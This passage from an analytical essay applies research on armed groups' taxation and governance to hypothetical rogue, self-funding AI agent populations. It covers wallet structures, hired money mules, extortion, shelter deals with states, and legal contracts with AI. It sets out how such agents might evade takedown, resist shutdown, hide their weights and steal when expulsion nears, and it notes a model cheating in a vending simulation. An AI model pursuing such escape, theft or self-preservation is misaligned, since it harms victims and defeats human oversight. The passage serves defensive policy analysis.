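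In Qu and colleagues' account, the developer has access to the shared fund. In a rogue population, a coordinating agent would have to take over that role. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and $500 for each, and that under the tax arrangement each copy has paid in $100:

| Arrangement | Money in the central wallet | Largest loss if someone seizes one wallet | What the center can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
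| Shared | $500,000 | $500,000 | All the money for compute |
| Private with a tax | $100,000 | $100,000 | Payments from the common fund |
| Independent | $0 | $500 | Nothing |

Independent wallets are the safest from seizure, but they also give a center the least control. A coordinator with a shared wallet can stop a copy by refusing to pay for its compute, but anyone who captures that wallet can stop every copy. Nobody can do either when each copy has its own wallet. Under the tax arrangement, a copy with $400 left can run for more than two weeks at $168 a week even if it earns nothing, so losing the coordinator's support would not stop it immediately.

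The tax also gives copies a reason to stop paying. If it takes a fifth of each paying copy's surplus, and nonpayers still benefit from the common fund, nonpayers grow by 10 percent a week while payers grow by 8 percent. This is the same gap as in the political message example, so nonpayers would also go from 1 percent of the population to half in nearly five years. The coordinator can't take the money itself because it doesn't have the keys to the private wallets.

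A shared wallet avoids this problem because the coordinator decides which copies get money to multiply. The coordinator acts as the breeder in Müller and colleagues' sense. But if it always funds the best earners, it selects for earning as surely as independent wallets do.

The coordinator could still discipline copies that hold their own money if it had other kinds of power, such as control over software updates or access to a better model, but these would give defenders another central point to attack. Independent wallets also share weaknesses. A stablecoin issuer can freeze many addresses at once, and a flaw in the copies' shared software could expose every wallet.

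Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets and the tax arrangement to appear first, because both pay the developer. Early self-funding agents may therefore be easier to stop than later ones. If defenders then concentrate on seizing central wallets, the populations that remain will tend to be those with independent wallets. These populations are harder to shut down and harder for any single agent to direct. It would also be harder to stop their copies from competing for the same victims or jobs.

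### Hired humans

Weinstein's recruitment problem could return if agents hire people to pass on money, lend accounts or keep computers running. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world. Unlike copies of an agent, these people choose whether to take the job, and the agent can't see their motives. An agent that offers immediate pay and no cause to believe in will mostly attract what Weinstein calls consumers, people who join for short-term gain.

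A money mule who keeps $900 and forwards $8,100 could keep all $9,000 instead. Someone who cares only about money has a reason to forward it only if they expect more than nine further jobs at the same rate. Since most mules lasted for only one transfer, the promise of future work would be worth little. Mules who thought the job was real had less reason to steal, which may have helped the criminals who hired them.

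Armed groups can use local contacts to find out whom to trust. *Who Can We Trust with a Gun* examines this method in militia recruitment. An agent hiring strangers online has no such contacts, though it could check reviews or start people on small jobs. It could also look for sympathizers. Qu and colleagues think some people may release self-sovereign agents for ideological reasons or as experiments, and they might also run a server for one without pay. In Weinstein's terms these people would be investors, but an AI population known for paying well would also attract consumers and could not easily tell the two apart.

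A dishonest mule can steal a payment or go to the police, but has no control over the agents. Someone who hosts the computers the agents run on has much more power, because they can switch the machines off and may be able to copy any wallet keys stored on them. If 20 of the 1,000 copies ran on one person's computers, that person could steal $10,000 if each copy had its own wallet, or all $500,000 if one of those 20 held the key to a shared wallet.

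## Whether AI populations would tax, govern or strike bargains

Some rebel groups run something close to a state. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) describes an armed group in eastern Congo, the Nduma Defense of Congo-Renouvelé, that had 2,377 fighters and administrators in 2017. It controlled 108 villages and took a census so it could tax their 38,480 adults. It also had an anthem and its own legal system, under which it punished theft and tax evasion. Whether AI agents would do anything similar depends on why rebels tax and govern.

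### Bandits who settle down

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, compares two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves. People who expect this produce very little, so soon there is little to steal. A stationary bandit settles, takes a regular share as tax and keeps other thieves out. People can keep the rest, so they produce more, and the bandit ends up richer. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but suppressed other bandits. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred this to roving bandits.

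A stationary bandit has what Olson calls an "encompassing interest" in the territory. A bandit who takes a share $s$ of all income also gets that share of any increase. Spending a dollar on roads or policing therefore pays only if it raises total income by at least

$$\frac{1}{s}$$

dollars. A bandit who takes a third would spend the dollar if it added $3 or more. The argument also works in reverse. A ruler who expects to lose power soon does better to confiscate any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in the meantime.

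Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's theory assumes the bandit maximizes profit, which Stalin and Mao did not do. An AI agent built to maximize revenue might fit the theory better than they did, though an agent with some other goal might not.

### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Sánchez de la Sierra tested a version of this theory with yearly data, starting in 1995, on 239 villages and the 411 mines linked to them. Surveyors spent a week in each village reconstructing its history with local specialists and checking it against private interviews with households. The data still rely on people's memories of events up to two decades old.

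Two price rises made the test possible. In 2000, demand for coltan jumped ahead of the release of Sony's PlayStation 2, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram, then collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe place for their money. Congo produced too little gold to affect the world price, and the coltan jump came from speculation in the industry, so local fighting is unlikely to have caused either rise.

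The two minerals are very different to tax. A coltan miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, which an armed group can easily inspect at a roadblock. A gold miner produces ten grams at most and can swallow them. Sánchez de la Sierra estimates the following effects of doubling each mineral's price, in percentage points:

| Outcome in a given year | Coltan | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| An armed group controls the mine | +7 | No clear effect |
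| An armed group taxes minerals leaving the mine | +6 | No clear effect |
| An armed group controls the village | No clear effect | +12 |
| An armed group provides security in the village | No clear effect | +15 |
| Someone attacks the village or its mines | +20 | No clear effect |

When coltan became more valuable, armed groups fought over the mines, settled there and taxed the output. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, from which traders could export the coltan. When gold became more valuable, armed groups settled instead in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the money, because they could tax people and markets there. An index of the groups' control, services and taxes rose by 0.16 standard deviations at coltan mines, and an index of their control and services rose by 0.33 in gold villages.

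Armed groups needed more government to tax income that could be hidden, such as income from gold. When the gold price doubled, an armed group became 7 percentage points more likely to run a tax administration in the village, while it became 5 points less likely to do so when the coltan price doubled. Groups seem to have been less interested in administering villages when they could collect money at a roadblock.

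People governed by bandits were better off under some groups but not others. An index of savings, weddings and migration into the village was 0.24 standard deviations higher under local and regional militias and 0.32 higher under army units running their own rackets, but no higher under armed groups from outside the area. Armed groups may have chosen villages that were already getting richer, but a separate comparison based on which groups withdrew after a peace agreement also found a benefit from militias and no clear benefit from outsiders.

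### Income without subjects

Congolese armed groups governed because they lived off other people's production and could control the places where those people worked or spent their earnings. Neither condition holds for most online income. An agent that steals cryptocurrency or sells translations earns the money itself, so it has nobody to tax, and it has no territory to keep competitors out of.

A population of AI agents would also have a tiny encompassing interest, which is Olson's term for a stake in the total income of the people it takes from. If it took 0.1 percent of the income of a large group of potential victims, then by Olson's formula it would spend a dollar on protecting them only if that dollar raised their income by at least $1,000.

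Agents also have less need for popular support. Rebels depend on local people for food, labor and information, and even brutal groups try to win some of them over. Armed groups in the Congo study ran propaganda campaigns in 41 percent of the periods when they controlled a village, with mixed success. Households considered village militias legitimate 75 percent of the time, but groups from outside the area only 17 percent. AI agents can supply most of their own labor, and they do better if the public never notices them. They might still want satisfied customers or sympathizers willing to host them, but they can get these by serving a few people well, without governing.

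A hacked computer is a partial exception. An agent that plans to stay has reason to fix the flaw it came in through, which helps keep other intruders out, and to leave the owner enough processing power that they don't complain. Olson describes the same kind of restraint, though here the territory is a single machine.

Agents that extort money come closer to taxing people. Locking a company's files once and demanding payment is roving banditry. A weekly charge for leaving the company alone is more like a tax, but a stationary bandit also has to keep others from collecting one. Suppose a group of businesses would earn $1,000 a week if nobody extorted them, and their earnings fall by $10 for each percentage point that extortionists demand. If $n$ extortionists each choose the most profitable rate given what the others charge, each demands a share of $1/(n+1)$:

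| Extortionists | Combined rate | Businesses' earnings before paying | Income per extortionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $500 | $250 |
| 3 | 75% | $250 | $62.50 |
| 9 | 90% | $100 | $10 |

When nine extortionists target the same businesses, each has a reason to protect them from the other eight. But an agent on the internet usually can't protect them unless it secures their computers and somehow keeps its own access. Without that protection, extortion would probably ruin the businesses and pay badly.

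The most plausible example of AI government is an agent that runs a marketplace where other agents or criminals trade. If buyers pay through the site, the operator sees every sale and can take a cut, as armed groups did with coltan. At a 5 percent commission, a dollar spent on settling disputes or expelling cheats pays for itself if it brings in at least $20 in extra trade. If traders met on the site but paid each other privately, their sales would be easy to hide, like gold, and the operator would have to charge for membership instead, much as armed groups charged people to work at gold mines.

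Such an operator would have reasons to make and enforce rules. But its subjects could leave much more easily than Congolese villagers could, which would limit what it could charge them. It would also govern only their trade. A marketplace that reliably punished sellers for passing off fake passwords as stolen ones would keep order among its traders without helping the people whose passwords were for sale.

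### When bandits can no longer tax

If the prospect of future income restrains bandits, taking it away could make them more dangerous. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024) studied such a case in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*. From 2005, a rebel group, the FDLR, controlled remote villages in Basile, a district of eastern Congo. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *On the Ends of the State*, the group grew out of Rwandan forces and militias that carried out the 1994 genocide, and was known as one of the most brutal in the region. Yet in Basile it ran courts, collected about $65 a year from each household and protected the villages, which suffered half as many attacks as other villages in the study.

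In 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations launched Kimia II, an operation that sent about 30,000 soldiers against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The rebels left the villages almost without a fight and moved into the nearby forest. The army took over most of the villages but guarded them poorly, and the FDLR came back to rob them.

Before Kimia II, the FDLR attacked about 7 percent of the villages it controlled each year. Henn and colleagues estimate that the operation raised this share by 24 percentage points, and that pillage accounted for about 90 percent of the increase. The effect lasted four to five years, until the army established firmer control. Households paid about $24 less a year overall, but the share of villages with a kidnapping in a given year rose from 6 to 30 percent.

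A simple calculation explains the change. One raid on a village brought in $5,465 worth of goods on average, while taxing it brought in $17,902 a year, or about $1,490 a month:

$$\frac{\$5{,}465}{\$1{,}490} \approx 3.7 \text{ months}$$

A group that expected to keep taxing villagers for long enough gained more by leaving their property alone. Once the army had made regular taxation impossible, the FDLR had no future taxes to lose by taking everything. The raiders avoided villages where soldiers were present and targeted richer households, which suggests that they were after loot rather than fighting back or taking revenge. In interviews, 22 FDLR members described 51 attacks and gave pillage as the motive for 42.

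Closing off lawful income could have a similar effect on an AI agent that has something to lose. Suppose an agent clears $200 a month from a freelance account, and a client gives it access to a wallet containing $1,000. The agent would lose the account if it stole the money, so theft is profitable only if it expects to lose the account within five months anyway. If the platform announces that it will expel all unverified workers next month, those agents lose their reason not to steal while they still have access. Likewise, if the marketplace operator holds $200,000 of customers' deposits and earns $50,000 a month, it gains more by stealing the deposits once it expects to be shut down within four months.

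Henn and colleagues tested whether the FDLR, an armed group in eastern Congo, plundered villages simply because it had lost income. If so, it should have raided villages everywhere, but attacks did not rise in the villages it could still tax regularly. This supports the view that the group stole because it had lost a long-term stake in the other villages, not because it was poorer. The corresponding danger is that AI agents might steal after losing such a stake, which is narrower than the danger that poor agents turn to crime.

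The parallel fails in other ways too. When the FDLR lost its tax income, it kept its weapons and fighters and could survive in the forest. An agent that loses its income can no longer buy compute, so it may shut down before it can steal anything. If it loses a freelance account, it usually loses access to the clients as well. And it might never have held back from stealing, since one copy can build a good reputation while another steals under a different name.

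Henn and colleagues conclude that driving rebels out by force works better when the state can prevent crime afterward. For AI agents, this is an argument for cutting off their compute and access to clients' money at the same time as their income, without warning.

### Sharing the income

A government may also decide to take a share of a business it can't control. Snyder distinguishes four modes of extraction, according to who gets the income from a resource, and ranks them as rulers and private producers would:

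| Mode | Who gets the income | Rulers' ranking | Producers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The rulers | 1 | 4 |
| Joint | Both | 2 | 2 |
| None | Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Private | The producers | 4 | 1 |

Rulers prefer no extraction to private extraction, because rich producers could finance a rival. They usually can't monopolize a lootable resource, so joint extraction is the best they can get. Producers would rather keep everything, but they will share if rulers can credibly threaten to shut down the business. Rulers can also offer benefits, such as legal status or protection from competitors.

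Snyder counts Siaka Stevens's bargain with Sierra Leone's Lebanese merchants as joint extraction. The merchants' money helped pay for rice imports and police barracks. But Stevens kept the army to 2,000 soldiers because he feared a coup, and this weakened the threat behind the bargain as the merchants grew richer. The bargain also depended on personal ties, which made it hard to pass on to a successor.

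Until about 1990, some 25 ethnic armies were fighting Burma's government, many of them with opium money. By 1997 most of them had accepted ceasefires that let them keep the drug trade. The government got its share partly by laundering the profits. A 1990 amnesty raised about $100 million by letting people pay a 25 percent tax on assets they could not show they had obtained legally. Khun Sa, a drug lord with a private army, surrendered in 1996 and invested in hotels and a motorway. Narcotics brought more than half a billion dollars a year into the economy, more than the government's official tax revenue.

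A state could shelter AI agents on similar terms, by letting them run in its data centers and ignoring foreign requests to shut them down. In the population model described earlier, each copy spends $10 a day on replacing copies lost to takedowns. Ending the takedowns would save that money, so 15,667 copies could pay the state up to about $157,000 a day, or $57 million a year. These figures are invented, but payments of this size would probably interest a small, isolated government more than a large one. Snyder notes that joint extraction of illegal goods is easier for rulers insulated from American pressure, as in Burma and North Korea.

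AI agents would be attractive partners to a ruler for the same reasons the Lebanese merchants were. They can reach foreign markets, and they would depend on the ruler's favor because they have no citizenship or legal standing. A ruler who hosts their machines could also threaten to switch them off.

But a host government could take more than Stevens could, because he needed the merchants' credit and contacts. If it had access to an agent's weights, it could copy them, run its own version and keep all the income. Public extraction, which Snyder considers unworkable for lootable resources, might then be possible. Agents would have good reason to distrust a host unless they could hide their weights from it or keep copies elsewhere. A criminal group with its own servers could offer similar terms, like the militia that leases land to scam compounds, but it would have less power to keep the police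 away.

Governments that don't want to shelter crime could instead license rogue agents to do lawful work and tax them. An agent would gain from this if the tax cost less than hiding. For the freelance agent that spends $1 per job on false identities and lost balances, a license would be worth at most $1 per job. The government would also need to see the income, which is easier when agents sell on a licensed platform than when they are paid privately between wallets.

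A more serious problem is that a generous deal can encourage others to seek one. In 2003 the Sun City agreement brought several Congolese rebel groups into the national army. Henn and colleagues find that the state's control of the affected villages rose from under 10 percent to 40 percent within three years, with no increase in violence. But new armed groups multiplied afterward, and some demanded government or army posts. The timing doesn't prove the agreement caused this, but it fits the view that rebellion had become a way to get a job. Releasing a population of AI agents takes far fewer people than starting a rebellion, so an amnesty for escaped agents could easily lead people to release more.

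### Contracts with AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a broader bargain, in which the law would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue over certain wrongs. The proposal aims to prevent a catastrophic conflict with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most tasks, but much of the argument also applies to agents whose only goal is to keep running.

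Salib and Goldstein describe the current situation between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would gain from peace. The law treats an AI as property. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner has reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down. Humans also can't credibly promise not to shut it down, since they could break the promise later.

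Salib and Goldstein propose many small trades rather than a peace treaty, because they think nobody could enforce a treaty after one side had destroyed the other. For example, an AI might trade a medical discovery for computing power under a contract that a court could enforce. Each trade would benefit both sides, and an attack would end all future trade. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that corporations and states, which are not human either, already have contract rights.

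The argument depends on both sides expecting trade to last. Let $v$ be one side's monthly gain from trade, $p$ the chance each month that trade continues into the next, and $B$ what that side would gain by attacking. Trade is the better choice if

$$\frac{v}{1-p} > B$$

If trade is worth $10,000 a month and an attack would bring in $100,000, $p$ must be above 90 percent for trade to be the more profitable choice. The FDLR faced the same calculation, and so do humans dealing with the agents. A government that expects to find a way to eliminate the agents next year has little reason to honor a long contract with them.

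Trade can also change who would win a fight. An AI that earns money can buy more compute, which increases $B$, just as the Lebanese merchants' profits eventually paid for private armies. $v$ may also fall if humans have less and less to offer. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can still benefit both sides when AI is better at everything, because humans would keep a comparative advantage in some work. They also say private rights would not prevent every conflict, and the law would need to impose duties on AIs as well.

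Owning property might nevertheless make some agents more cautious. Under present law, a rogue agent has no savings that a court would protect, so it has no lawful property to lose by committing a crime. If it owned money in a bank, a court could seize it as a penalty, much as Burma's government could presumably have seized Khun Sa's hotels. A government could also require a deposit. An agent that had put up $1,000 and earned $200 a month from licensed work would lose $3,400 over a year if caught stealing and expelled.

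It is hard to know which agents have made an agreement. Unlike a corporation, an AI agent could secretly copy itself, register one copy, pay its deposit and let the unregistered copies steal. Even an honest agent might not be able to speak for copies that hold their own money and no longer share its aims. Some models also cheat when a deal is easy to break, as GPT-6 Sol did in the vending simulation when it kept goods it had not paid for. A government could reasonably buy a translation from a rogue agent and pay on delivery, but it would take a much greater risk if it stopped pursuing the whole population in return for a promise to stop stealing.
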